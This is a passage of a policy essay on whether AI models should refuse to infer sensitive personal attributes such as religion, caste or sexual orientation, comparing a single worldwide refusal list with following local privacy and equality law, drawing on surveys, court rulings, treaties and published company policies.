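In all four countries, people tended to reject inferences about intelligence and trustworthiness, mainly because they thought a face couldn't show either. OpenAI gave much the same reason for training GPT-4o not to judge intelligence from a voice. People disagreed most about skin colour and beauty, both within and between countries. On average, they leaned towards accepting inferences about emotional expression, even in hiring, although the EU bans employers from using software to make such inferences about applicants.

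Japanese participants were the most critical overall and Kenyans the least. In Japan, 58% of the reasons people gave were negative, compared with 55% in Argentina, 51% in the United States and 43% in Kenya. Age differences between the samples may explain some of this gap, since more than half of the Kenyan participants were under 35, but only about a fifth of the Japanese were. The wording also differed slightly, with the Spanish version asking whether an inference was "reasonable" rather than "justifiable".

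In every country, participants who read about hiring were more likely than those who read about adverts to call an inference irrelevant. Everywhere except Kenya, they were also more likely to mention harm or express distrust of AI.

These results provide little evidence about the attributes that privacy laws restrict, because none of the eight inferences concerned religion, politics, health or sexual orientation. The closest was skin colour, which the European Commission treats as separate from race.

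*Putting Privacy into Perspective* (2019) covers more kinds of information, but in only one country. It reports how sensitive 601 German internet users considered 40 types of data. Medical history scored 4.60, almost the same as a home address (4.61) and below a passport number (4.99). Of these three, Article 9 of the GDPR restricts only medical history. The respondents may have been thinking of fraud, which is a good reason to protect a passport number but has little to do with what a model should infer. Neither study can show whether, for example, Indians and Germans would rank the sensitivity of religion, caste and health in the same order.

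### Image descriptions for blind people

Blind people often use a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud. A screen reader can convey a photograph only if it has a written description, which an AI model can now supply. If the model declines to mention race, gender or disability, a blind user loses that information.

*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) summarises earlier research which found that blind and low-vision people want descriptions on social networks to include race, gender and physical appearance. Their preferences vary between settings such as dating sites and news.

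For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 screen-reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender, so they could speak both as people who need descriptions and as people whom a description might get wrong. Overall, they wanted to know more about other people's appearance than current descriptions include. This was especially important to 19 of them when the conversation was about identity.

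Several participants described difficulties caused by not knowing someone's race or gender. A Black deafblind man argued online with an activist who accused him of talking to her the way men typically talk to women, but he hadn't known she was a woman. An Indian participant learned that a co-worker was Black only from a remark about unequal pay, and regretted not having been able to talk with her about such things sooner. Another participant spent a long time searching blogs and websites to find out whether a business's owner was a Black woman. These participants still tried to infer race and gender from voices, turns of phrase and stereotypes, even when a model didn't provide that information.

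They were also wary of being described wrongly. Nineteen knew that others had misrepresented them, usually by race or gender. Of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants, nine said that this had affected them badly, compared with four of the 17 people of colour. One participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried Microsoft's Seeing AI app on photographs of themselves. The app's descriptions included a 35-year-old woman and a 50-year-old man.

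When the writer of a description can't ask the person in the picture, 24 of the 25 participants preferred visible details to labels, such as skin tone instead of race, or a white cane instead of "blind". Developers could adopt this compromise fairly easily, but it works less well for people who have never seen colour, and one participant asked what "medium skin tone" means to them. Two others thought that a sighted describer who had assumed somebody's identity should say so, because leaving it out withholds information from blind people.

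The participants disagreed about whether AI should describe these attributes at all. Six wanted the feature released despite its mistakes, and one described it as "something rather than nothing". Nine wanted companies to wait until they had dealt with bias, and ten doubted that such descriptions would ever be appropriate. Nearly all wanted the people in photographs to control how AI describes them and to be able to opt out.

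The interviewees gave their opinions of AI several years ago, when the systems were much weaker. Bennett and colleagues also recruited through activist groups, whose members probably know more about biased AI than most blind people do. More accurate models would answer some of the objections, but not the objection that gender identity isn't visible in a photograph. The interviews still support an accessibility exception like Microsoft's, provided the model describes what is visible and uses an identity label only if the person has supplied one.

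In a US study, *Shared Privacy Concerns of the Visually Impaired and Sighted Bystanders*, Akter, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) asked 128 visually impaired people about wearing camera glasses that would describe others at a social gathering, and asked 136 sighted people similar questions about being described. The glasses would report 11 kinds of information, including age, gender, ethnicity, emotion and weight. Both groups worried that the AI would misdescribe people. Some visually impaired participants also considered it impolite to ask for certain details, such as a person's weight. Earlier research cited in the paper found that bystanders were more willing to share such information with disabled people than with others, but only up to a limit.

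### What people say, and whom researchers ask

What people say about privacy often doesn't match what they do, which researchers call the privacy paradox. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) argues that many experiments on it are misleading because they treat all personal information as interchangeable, although people make more effort to protect sensitive data. Still, people can object to an inference in a survey without having to give up a useful assistant. Wang and Feamster warn that their participants might behave differently in their own conversations. One of the ChatGPT users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues said that help with writing emails mattered more than the intrusion on personal boundaries.

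Averages can also hide the objections of the people with the most to lose. Suppose 100 employees rate their comfort with a model guessing their sexual orientation. Ninety-five rate it 5 out of 5, while the other five, who are gay and haven't told anyone at work, rate it 1. The average is 4.8, which looks like near-unanimous approval, although the guess endangers only the people who objected. A similar split appeared in the interviews with screen-reader users, where wrong descriptions had hurt most of the transgender and non-binary participants but only a minority of the people of colour. A developer can use surveys to learn what most users would find helpful or creepy, but needs other evidence, such as where people face violence or prosecution, to decide how much weight to give a small group's objection.

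The samples are also narrow. Of the ten groups these studies questioned, five were American and one was German. Another group, the screen-reader users, was probably mostly American too, because a researcher at an American university recruited them through her own contacts. The other three groups, in Argentina, Japan and Kenya, all belong to the survey about faces. None of the groups was in India, China, Turkey or Saudi Arabia, whose lists of protected or sensitive attributes differ most from Western ones.

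Researchers have also mostly asked people about inferences from their own chats or about strangers in invented scenarios. The sighted bystanders were closest to the position of the colleague who might be Sikh, but they imagined a blind stranger at a party rather than a manager with a few weeks of their messages.

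## The case for one rule everywhere

The colleague who might be Sikh could work in Leeds for a manager in Toronto, at a firm that buys its software from California. If the model has a single worldwide list of attributes it declines to infer, the manager gets the same answer wherever these people are. A developer can choose that list on principle (the universal policy), which requires an argument for each entry, or combine every country's restrictions (the strictest-common policy), which requires only an accurate record of each country's laws.

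### Attributes that human rights treaties name

Human rights treaties are a natural source for a universal list because governments from every region negotiated them. In 1966 the UN adopted two covenants, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. Both prohibit discrimination on the same grounds as the Universal Declaration, a list that includes property and ends with "other status". A developer who used only the named grounds would stop a model from guessing whether someone owns a house, but let it guess whether they have HIV.

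The UN's Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (CESCR) interprets the second covenant much more broadly in its General Comment No. 20 (2009). It places caste under "birth" and trade union membership under "opinion", and links discrimination by regional accent to national or ethnic origin. Under "other status" it recognises age, disability, sexual orientation, gender identity, health (including HIV) and place of residence. Residence covers whether a person is registered in an urban or rural area, which fits China's household registration system well. The committee says its list is not exhaustive, and that other grounds usually qualify when they reflect the experience of vulnerable groups that have suffered marginalisation.

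The treaties therefore yield either a short list with odd gaps or a long, open-ended one, depending on who reads them. They also mostly concern how people are treated, rather than what others infer about them. An exception is the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *General recommendation XXIX on article 1, paragraph 1, of the Convention (Descent)* (2002), which urges governments to act against companies that "investigate the descent background of applicants for employment". A recruiter who asks a model which community an applicant's surname suggests is doing this. But India, where the most people would benefit from such a rule, disputes the committee's view that the treaty on racial discrimination covers caste.

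### How much harm exposure does

A second test for putting an attribute on the refusal list is how badly people could be hurt if others learned it, or thought they had. Sexual orientation and HIV status rank high. The test draws on Solove's *Data Is What Data Does*, which proposes regulating harm and risk instead of types of data.

A worldwide list is hard to write because the harm from an inference depends on where people live. About two-thirds of Danish employees belong to a trade union, so guessing that a Dane is a member rarely hurts anyone. In Colombia, thousands of trade unionists have been murdered since the 1970s. A developer who averages harm across all users will give little weight to the danger in Colombia, while one who uses the worst case will stop the model from inferring union membership in Denmark too.

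Using the worst case differs from the strictest-common policy because it selects attributes by the danger of inferring them, rather than by whether a statute lists them. It protects gay people in Saudi Arabia, even though that country's list of sensitive data omits sexual orientation. It probably leaves out clothing, which Turkey's list includes.

Solove might reject any such list, because ranking attributes by harm still starts from the type of data. The same guess about an illness can help a doctor and hurt a job applicant. The ranking is a fair guide to which guesses need the most care, but not to who should be allowed to ask for them.

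### Whether the guess is well founded

A model might also decline to make a guess because the guess would be a bad one. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that EU data protection law gives people some control over the data a company collects about them, but very little over how the company evaluates them. They propose a new right to close this gap. It would cover "high-risk inferences", meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and those that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing such inferences at scale, a company would have to explain:

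- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person concerned could then challenge the result. If a lender wrongly records that Jessie owns a home, Jessie can prove otherwise. If it predicts that Jade will default on a loan within five years, nobody can disprove that today. Jade can only argue that the evidence was irrelevant, incomplete or unreliable, and the lender would not have to change its prediction.

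Germany once had a similar rule for credit scoring. It required scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and it barred lenders from basing a prediction only on someone's address.

This test is stricter than OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o, which let the model answer if the audio plausibly supported the guess. For Wachter and Mittelstadt, even an accurate guess can fail if its source is unacceptable, as a colleague's private messages might be. They also argue that people's expecting a practice doesn't justify it, since a practice can become normal without becoming desirable.

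The proposal fits a lender better than a chatbot, because a lender knows in advance which inferences it will draw. A chatbot's developer could justify broad classes of inference, such as guessing age from writing style, but not each guess. The right to challenge an inference is also awkward for sensitive attributes, because a colleague wrongly labelled Sikh may have to tell the manager their actual religion to correct the record.

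### Eight attributes under three tests

The table applies the tests to eight attributes. The treaty column counts only grounds that the two covenants name. The harm ratings describe what usually happens when an attribute becomes known, and reasonable people could dispute some of them. The harm test rules out an attribute if its harm rating is high, and the evidence test rules one out if the usual guess rests on weak evidence.

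| Attribute | Named in the covenants | Harm if known | Usual quality of the guess | Tests that put it off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | yes | medium, as it is often visible anyway | weak from text | treaty, evidence |
| Sexual orientation | no | high | weak | harm, evidence |
| Caste | no | high | good from some South Asian surnames | harm |
| Age | no | low | fair from text | none |
| Accent | no | low | good from a recording | none |
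| HIV status | no | high | weak | harm, evidence |
| Trade union membership | no | medium | weak | evidence |
| Wealth | yes, as "property" | medium | weak from text | treaty, evidence |

No attribute is off limits on all three tests. If the developer adopts CESCR's reading of the covenant, however, all eight attributes meet the treaty test, and sexual orientation and HIV status are off limits on all three. Under that reading, a developer who required any two tests would block six attributes and allow guesses about age and accent. That list is sensible, but the treaty test has no effect on it, because every attribute meets that test and is blocked if the harm is high or the evidence is weak.

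The disagreement is sharpest over caste. The evidence test allows a model to guess caste from a surname because someone who knows the surnames can often guess correctly. That accuracy also makes the guess dangerous. Seemingly strong evidence of HIV status can mislead. Tenofovir and emtricitabine treat HIV, but many people take the same combination to avoid catching it, so a prescription for both doesn't prove that someone has the virus.

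The evidence ratings will also go out of date fastest. Solove cites an overview of 327 studies in which researchers inferred attributes ranging from occupation to religion, and warns that people keep discovering new things AI can infer. Harm is therefore the best basis for choosing which attributes go on the list, since it is the reason anyone would want the model to decline. The quality of the evidence is more useful for attributes that are not on the list, where it can determine whether the model answers plainly, hedges or says it can't tell.

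### Whether a guess can wrong someone by itself

The harm test gives no reason to decline a guess that nobody will act on or find out about. Some philosophers think even such a guess can wrong the person it is about. Basu argues for this in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* through a series of cases. In one, Mark has been sober for eight months and comes home from a reception where somebody spilled wine on his sleeve. His partner, Maria, smells it and concludes he has been drinking. Basu thinks Maria owes Mark an apology for the belief itself, even though the evidence supported it.

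Mark might be hurt only because Maria's belief is false or because she let it show, so Basu imagines a case with neither feature. A racist hermit finds Sanjeev's photograph in a discarded alumni newsletter and concludes that Sanjeev smells of curry. Sanjeev happens to have just cooked curry, so the belief is true, and he will never hear of it. Basu thinks the hermit still wrongs him. Because the hermit had no good evidence, Basu adds the example of Sherlock Holmes, who reasons carefully from good evidence and still annoys everyone he meets. Basu thinks this is because Holmes treats people as "objects to be studied, predicted, and managed".

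Holmes is the closest of these characters to a language model, but the example is a poor basis for a list of attributes to block. People resent his deductions about custard tarts as well as those about crimes. If the wrong lies in the way Holmes looks at people, it doesn't depend on the attribute, so the example doesn't help a developer decide whether to block guesses about religion but allow guesses about food. Basu is also writing about what people owe one another, so the argument applies most directly to the manager who asks the question and believes the answer.

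In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre acknowledge the intuition behind these cases but reject the conclusion. They argue that a belief wrongs someone only through something else, such as a racist attitude behind it or a failure to look for more evidence. Their main objection concerns degrees of confidence. If your partner smelled the wine and went from 10% to 80% confident that you were drinking again, without quite believing it, you would probably still be hurt. Yet it is hard to see how your partner could have a moral duty to ignore relevant evidence when estimating a probability. They say the same about someone at a party who thinks that a non-white guest "probably" works for the caterer, a judgment with the same form as the answer "probably Sikh".

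*Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) distinguishes beliefs from degrees of confidence to defend the idea that a belief can wrong someone. On this view, forming a belief closes an inquiry but becoming more confident does not, so a hedged guess is less objectionable than an unhedged one, at least if the manager who reads "probably Sikh" keeps an open mind. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses a much more permissive "Inference Principle", under which someone who obtained information legitimately may draw any conclusion from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. It would permit the inference if the manager had received the colleague's messages in the ordinary course of work, but not if the manager had broken into the colleague's account.

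A developer can use one idea from this dispute without settling it. Under a view called moral encroachment, which Enoch and Spectre discuss but don't defend, a belief needs stronger evidence when more is at stake morally. Your partner would need better evidence to conclude that you are drinking again than that you are biting your nails again. Similarly, a developer could require better evidence before a model states a guess about someone's religion than about their favourite sport. This threshold would still let the model answer when the evidence was overwhelming.

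### Whether a company has the authority to choose

People who accept all these arguments may still object that nobody authorised a company to decide this for the world. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues raise this objection to the constitution Anthropic published to describe Claude's intended values and character. They counted 17 outside commenters in its credits. As far as they could tell from public profiles, all lived in the United States or Europe, most were British, and none was a human rights expert. They also quote a reviewer who called the constitution "a document about values, but not about governance", because it doesn't say how outsiders can contest or revise those values.

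This is only indirect evidence about how a company would draw up a list of off-limits attributes, because the constitution is not such a list. But a narrow group of reviewers could do more harm to a list, because people rarely notice that a category is missing if they have never had to think about it. GPT-4o's rules on voices, for example, left out caste.

Wimmer and colleagues recommend anchoring the constitution in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. That would make the reasoning less parochial, but the eight attributes show that the developer would still have to choose. Their other suggestion, working directly with the communities affected, would help more. CESCR similarly asks governments to ensure that people who may be distinguished by a prohibited ground have a right to take part in choosing measures against discrimination.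 A developer could ask Dalit organisations about surnames and people with HIV about prescriptions, then publish the list with reasons and a way to challenge each entry.

The objection also applies to the alternatives. A company that copies national laws lets governments choose, and some of those governments prosecute the people the list is meant to protect. A legislature's authority over its own citizens doesn't give people elsewhere a reason to accept its choices. A company has less power than a legislature in one respect, because users can try another product if its model refuses them. That matters less if a few companies supply most of the models and copy one another's rules.

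### Groups that algorithms create

Even a carefully chosen list can only contain attributes that have names. Wachter's *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* examines how software also sorts people by characteristics outside such lists. Companies already use groups such as dog owners, gamblers and "sad teens" to target adverts or set prices. AI systems can also use mouse movements or clicking patterns to sort people into categories that no human could describe. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of an online shop that charges users of a certain browser extra after finding that they are less attentive to prices.

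If a group, such as the users of a particular browser, correlates with race or sex, it is a proxy and existing law can deal with it. Wachter is interested in the groups that don't correlate with either. They rarely meet the usual tests for legal protection. Browser users, for example, have no shared identity and no history of oppression, and nobody thinks them inferior. But people in these groups can lose the same things as victims of ordinary discrimination, such as a loan, a job or some control over their lives.

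Wachter's solution is to treat membership of these groups as "artificially immutable" when people can't change it in practice. This can happen for five reasons:

- **Opacity:** people can't find out which group they are in or what defines it.
- **Vagueness:** a bank says that online behaviour counts, but not which behaviour or how much.
- **Instability:** the criteria change as the system learns.
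- **Involuntariness and invisibility:** the system measures things that people hardly control, such as eye movements during a video interview.
- **Lack of a social concept:** the group means nothing in human terms, so nobody can aim to join or leave it.

Wachter doesn't claim that every use of such a group is wrong, and leaves the justification to be worked out in context. Universities, for example, select for intelligence, which applicants can't change either. But Wachter also argues that decision criteria should be stable, transparent, backed by evidence and ethically acceptable, and that AI makes these standards "effectively impossible to meet in practice". Taken at face value, this would make most machine-learned hiring and lending unacceptable, including systems that treat applicants better than a biased manager would.

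A refusal list doesn't work for this problem because managers don't ask a chatbot which click-pattern group a colleague belongs to, so the model has no request to decline. The developer could instead require deployers not to base important decisions on criteria they can't explain to the people affected. This rule could apply worldwide without naming any attributes.

### Why the union of national lists keeps growing

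Under a strictest-common policy, the developer doesn't have to defend each entry, because some legislature has already chosen it. The cost is that the list has no natural limit. If L₁ is the first country's list, L₂ the second's and so on, the union after n countries is

Uₙ = L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ.

Adding another country's list to the union can't make the union shorter, because everything already in it stays. If a country repeals an entry, the union gets shorter only if no other country has the same entry.

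The twelve equality lists in the earlier table follow this pattern. In the table's order, the running total is 8 attributes after the Universal Declaration and the covenant on civil and political rights, 15 after Britain and 23 after France. The United States adds none. Canada, South Africa, India, New Zealand and China then add one each, for a total of 28. Nothing suggests that further lists would stop adding attributes.

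An open provision, such as Article 20 of the EU Charter, can cover any attribute, so a union of lists that includes even one is unlimited. A model that followed it could not infer anything about anyone. Semi-closed lists cause a milder version of the same problem.

An open equality clause lets people challenge any distinction, but the government or company can then justify it. No court applies these provisions as bans on noticing personal attributes. A strictest-common policy rules out inferring any attribute that could be the basis of a challenge, even where the distinction could be justified.

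### Counting only named grounds, in their own settings

The developer could make the union finite by counting only the grounds that a law names, and could narrow it by applying each ground only in the settings that the law covers, such as hiring, housing or shops. A genealogist who asks about a great-grandfather's surname would then get an answer, because family history isn't one of those settings.

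The repaired list would miss grounds that courts have added, such as HIV status in South Africa and region in China.

Some laws also have hardly any limits on where they apply. Under South Africa's constitution, "no person may unfairly discriminate" against anyone on its listed grounds, which include language, so those grounds would apply almost everywhere. If a customer writes to a shop's chatbot in Zulu, and the chatbot infers that the customer speaks Zulu and replies in Zulu, it has inferred a listed ground in a covered setting. The repaired policy forbids that, and would forbid the same thing for a Spanish speaker in Chicago. South African law allows the reply because it doesn't disadvantage the customer.

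Other results are less absurd but still hard to defend. New Zealand's equality law protects unemployed people, so the model would decline to tell a recruiter in Texas whether a CV suggests the applicant is out of work, even if the recruiter only wants to know how soon the applicant could start. The repaired union would also block guesses that some employers need for monitoring discrimination. It is much better than the raw union, but the developer would have to keep editing it by hand and justify each edit with the kind of argument the policy was supposed to make unnecessary.

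### When one strict market sets the rule for everyone

By following the strictest large market, a company can also reach a single rule without choosing either policy. Anu Bradford's account of this Brussels effect gives five conditions:

- the market is too valuable to leave;
- its regulators can enforce their rules;
- its rules are stricter than those elsewhere;
- the rules protect something that can't easily move abroad, such as consumers;
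- the company can't cheaply make a separate version for that market.

The EU's ban on inferring race or religion from biometric data meets the first four conditions fairly well. Whether it meets the last depends on how the developer implements the rule. A refusal trained into a model applies everywhere the model is used, and a developer who releases a model for download can't adjust it later for each country. But a developer who uses an instruction or a filter can easily switch it on for European users alone.

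In an invented example, a company earns €10 billion a year outside Europe and would spend €5 million a year to build and test a separate European version. If applying the European rule everywhere would cost 0.01% of that revenue, or €1 million, the company will keep one version. If it would cost 0.1%, or €10 million, the company will make two. Rules about guesses that customers seldom ask for, such as union membership from a face, should therefore spread more easily than rules about common ones, such as age.

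The published policies only partly fit the case for one rule everywhere. Anthropic extended a restriction like the EU's to everyone, but OpenAI and Meta made separate arrangements for the EU.

Other legislatures can also copy the rule. Solove calls heightened protection for sensitive data "quite trendy in privacy laws around the world" and traces it to EU law. Such copying slows the growth of the combined list of protected categories, because a country that adopts the EU's categories adds nothing new to the list.

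The drawback of following one market's law everywhere is that all users depend on one legislature. The EU's ban omits caste, so a company that copied it worldwide would leave out an attribute that matters to hundreds of millions of people who have no vote in European elections. Those people would also be affected if the EU later weakened its law. If the EU had adopted the leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, which would have removed automatic protection for inferred attributes, the same company could have relaxed its rules in Brazil and India too.

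### Easy to audit, but prone to over-refusal

A single rule is easy to check. Researchers in Nairobi and Oslo can put the same questions to the model, and if the answers differ in substance, something has gone wrong. Under local rules, the model would have to work out where both the user and the person being asked about are, and someone in Leeds could lose protection because the manager asking about them is in Toronto.

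A universal list keeps these advantages as long as the developer doesn't change it. The union keeps fewer of them, since any legislature can change it. If 190 countries each amended their laws once a decade, the developer would have to review the list 19 times a year. The union also lets any legislature add an attribute for the whole world, but none can remove one that another country keeps.

Over-refusal is harder to notice than a missed restriction. A regulator can fine a company for a forbidden guess, but a user who doesn't get a harmless answer usually gives up or rephrases the question. So companies probably have too little reason to keep either kind of list short.

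Some refusals would also protect the wrong people. In March 2024 Peruvian journalists used photographs of the country's president, Dina Boluarte, to identify Rolex watches missing from her asset declarations, and prosecutors opened an investigation. An AI model could do this work quickly, but it would have to infer a person's wealth from pictures. The covenants name property, so a universal list based on their text would block the request, and so would the raw union. A list based on harm might allow it if the developer counted the harm to Peruvians of not knowing about the watches.

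## The case for following local law

Legislatures and courts have already debated most of the attributes that a developer might put on a worldwide list. Under a locally adaptive policy, the developer follows their decisions, so the model declines to infer an attribute where the law restricts that inference and infers it elsewhere.

### Authority and local knowledge

German voters can remove the politicians who write German privacy law, but they have no say over an AI developer's policy team in San Francisco. Countries' privacy laws may also differ because their people want different things, in which case the differences aren't mistakes for a developer to correct. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), a ruling on search engines, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the balance between privacy and freedom of information "is likely to vary significantly around the world".

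This argument supports restrictions better than it supports permissions. A legislature that restricts guesses about religion has made a decision, but one that has never discussed such guesses hasn't decided that chatbots should make them, and a model that declines to guess there usually breaks no law. The argument is also weak where the government isn't accountable to the public, or where the guess is about someone who lives outside the country.

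Local legislators also know things that a foreign developer doesn't. In 1975 campaigners learned that Japanese companies were buying secret lists of the districts where *burakumin*, descendants of outcast communities, traditionally lived. The companies used the lists to screen job applicants by address. Osaka Prefecture responded in 1985 with an ordinance restricting such investigations. A developer in California would probably not think to restrict inferences from addresses, and a worldwide rule against them would be a nuisance almost everywhere else.

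A developer who follows local law must still decide which laws count, as the example of caste in India shows. India's constitution forbids caste discrimination, and the 2018 and 2019 drafts of its data protection law listed caste as sensitive data, but the 2023 act dropped the sensitive data category. A developer who follows only India's privacy law would therefore let the model guess caste in the country where the guess matters most. If the developer also rules out guesses about every ground of discrimination listed in the constitution, the model would decline to guess caste, but it would also decline to guess sex or place of birth.

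### Whose law applies

Suppose the firm has its head office in Texas, the manager works in Toronto, and the colleague who might be Sikh works in Leeds. If the model follows local law, its answer depends on which of these three places' laws it applies.

| Place that counts | What the model does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User (Toronto) | answers, because Ontario has no general privacy statute for private-sector staff | the person who wants the answer can choose the place |
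| Deployer (Texas) | answers, because the state's privacy act leaves out employees' data | a company can register almost anywhere |
| Person inferred about (Leeds) | declines, unless the colleague consents or another exception applies | the model usually doesn't know the place |

The colleague has the best claim, since the colleague bears most of the harm and is the only person whose consent would lift the British restriction. But courts won't defer to the developer's choice. EU and British law cover what a company does in the context of a local office's activities, wherever its computers are. Under that rule, French law applied to an American search engine in *Google v CNIL*, because Google's French subsidiary sold the advertising that paid for it. California's privacy act protects California residents, and China's reaches foreign companies that analyse the behaviour of people in China,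 so several laws can apply to one guess.

A cautious developer could check all three places and decline if any of their laws restricts the guess. This is a strictest-common policy applied to three lists instead of 190. The number of lists stays small only if the request concerns one person. If the manager uploads a group chat with members in twelve countries, the model has to apply twelve lists separately or merge them.

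### Locating people is itself an inference

Users are the easiest to locate because a service can look up their IP address, as Google does, although a virtual private network can make them appear to be in another country. The deployer's address is on its contract. The colleague has no connection to look up, so the model would have to work out the colleague's location from the messages, much as a roundabout, a mall and the price of karak pointed to Qatar. Residence is a protected ground in France, and Chinese law treats a person's movements as sensitive data, so the model would be guessing one protected attribute to find out whether it may guess another.

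The mistakes would also be systematic. A model might infer from a Punjabi surname and a mention of Vaisakhi, a Sikh festival, that the colleague is in India, whose new privacy act has no restricted category, and then answer the question. It would have used signs of the colleague's religion and ethnicity to rule out the British protection that a colleague called Smith at the next desk would keep.

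The model could ask the manager where the colleague works, but a manager who has been refused once will soon learn to name a country where the law permits the inference. In an employer's own software, a better solution is for the deployer to give the model the country from the personnel system, which already records which office employs each person. No such record exists when a private user asks about a neighbour.

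### Keeping the rules current

A developer that adapts to local law has to track every country's law, as it would under the strictest-common policy, but an outdated entry does damage in only one country. The entries need more detail, however, than the strictest-common list, which only has to name each attribute. To match the law, a local entry also has to include its exceptions, such as those for consent and household use.

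Training those details into a model would be slow, so they belong in instructions or filters that the developer can change quickly. OpenAI's Model Spec already has a suitable category for them, the "system" rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by user characteristics such as age. Its "root" rules are the same for every deployment.

*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended in September that a new AI Bill ban "emotional inference", with a public consultation on the exact list of banned practices. If the ban became law and, unlike the EU's, was not limited to biometric data and to workplaces and schools, a model in Leeds might have to stop telling users whether an email sounds angry, while a model in Dublin could still do so.

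Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology companies told the committee they would welcome more harmonised standards worldwide. The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but each difference between local laws does give them another rule they could break by mistake.

### How far one country's order reaches

Two EU rulings from 2019 are the nearest guide to whether a local rule is enough, though they concern what a company must hide rather than what it may infer. In 2015 the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, told Google that when people won the right to have links removed from searches for their name, it had to remove those links from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from its versions for EU countries. It later offered to block the results for anyone searching from the person's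 home country, whichever version they used. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000.

The CJEU mostly sided with Google. It reasoned that worldwide removal would protect people fully and that EU legislators could require it. But it found that they hadn't done so, and noted that many countries don't recognise the right. Google had to remove the links throughout the EU and use measures that prevent or at least "seriously discourage" people there from reaching them. EU law doesn't forbid going further, so a national regulator or court may weigh the competing rights and order worldwide removal. Zalnieriute (2020) stresses this point because many people had read the ruling as a plain win for Google.

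The CJEU decided *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) nine days later. Glawischnig-Piesczek, who had chaired the Green group in Austria's parliament, sued after Facebook failed to delete an insulting comment. A Vienna court issued an interim order against Facebook, which then blocked the comment only in Austria. The CJEU held that the EU's directive on electronic commerce doesn't prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide, so long as the order respects international law. The order can also cover reworded copies, but only if the company can find them without independently assessing the content.

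"Seriously discourage" is a helpful standard for a locally adaptive policy because it can be met even if a few people bypass the block. But the duty in *Google v CNIL* depends on where the searcher is. If the colleague lived in Lyon, a manager in Toronto could still find the links, even though the court recognised that searches from outside the EU can have "immediate and substantial effects" on someone inside it. A developer who copied this solution would protect the colleague only from managers in Europe.

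*Glawischnig-Piesczek* is harder to apply to a model's guesses than to published comments. A court can identify a defamatory comment and its near copies, but an order to stop a model guessing one person's religion would require the model to assess every new request, which looks like the independent assessment that the court in that case ruled out. Because of the case, a developer with careful local rules may still receive a worldwide order, and a second country might order the opposite.

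### OpenAI's localisation policy

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) describes a programme for governments that want AI suited to their own languages, laws and norms. One pilot is a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates the local curriculum.

OpenAI promises that localisation of ChatGPT and its other consumer products "will not override the binding rules throughout the Model Spec". Localisation may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why.

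The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec contains nearly the same promise, but adds "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy states the promise without that exception, though its next point allows omissions for legal reasons. The two texts agree as long as the law only requires ChatGPT to withhold things, but they differ if a law requires it to make an inference. Read literally, the Spec's exception would let such a law override even the privacy rule, and the February promise would not.

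OpenAI's red lines have no such exception. They apply to every deployment, including those for governments, and rule out helping with persecution or mass surveillance. A police request to identify which members of a group chat are probably gay would surely cross them. It is much less clear whether a tax office's request to estimate people's wealth from their photographs would.

The promise about notices covers fewer products. The Spec encourages businesses that build on OpenAI's models to give these notices but doesn't require them to, so an employer's assistant could apply a local rule without disclosing it. For questions about personal attributes, ChatGPT would also have to give the same notice about everyone. If it cited the law only when the evidence suggested that someone was gay, the notice would reveal what it had inferred.

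### The reported version for the United Arab Emirates

Three days after OpenAI published its policy, eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) summarised a report by the news site Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a new version of ChatGPT. This version would speak the local Arabic dialect and restrict content in line with Emirati law and values. OpenAI would make it by further training its existing model. It would keep ordinary ChatGPT available in the country, change it only where the law restricts content, and notify users when that happens.

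One person involved told Semafor that a main goal was for the chatbot to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". This claim is second-hand and rests on one unnamed source. If accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the promise not to alter the balance of facts.

The reported restrictions concern content rather than guesses about people, but the same method could change either. The state may also become an important deployer. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports a series of agreements signed in November. A government that runs a model in its own services knows where its users are, which removes the technical problem of location, but those users then have to worry about what the government wants to know about them.

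### What a wrong location costs

A developer can compare local rules with a worldwide refusal by counting the mistakes under each. For one kind of guess, let

- s be the share of requests from places that forbid the inference;
- e be the rate at which the system misjudges the location, taking a forbidding place for a permitting one or the reverse;
- h be the average harm of a forbidden answer;
- b be the average benefit of a permitted one.

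A worldwide refusal loses the benefit of every permitted answer, so its cost per request is (1 − s)b. Local rules go wrong only when the location is wrong. They then either give a forbidden answer or withhold a permitted one, at a cost of seh + (1 − s)eb. The worldwide refusal costs less when

h/b > (1 − e)(1 − s)/(es).

The numbers in this example are invented. If s = 0.2 and e = 0.05, the threshold is 0.76/0.01 = 76, so the worldwide refusal is better only if a forbidden answer does more than 76 times as much harm as a permitted one does good. In a million requests, the worldwide refusal withholds 800,000 useful answers. Under local rules, the model withholds 40,000, which is 760,000 fewer, but gives 10,000 forbidden answers.

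| Share from forbidding places (s) | Location errors (e) | Threshold for h/b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 3,996 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 76 |
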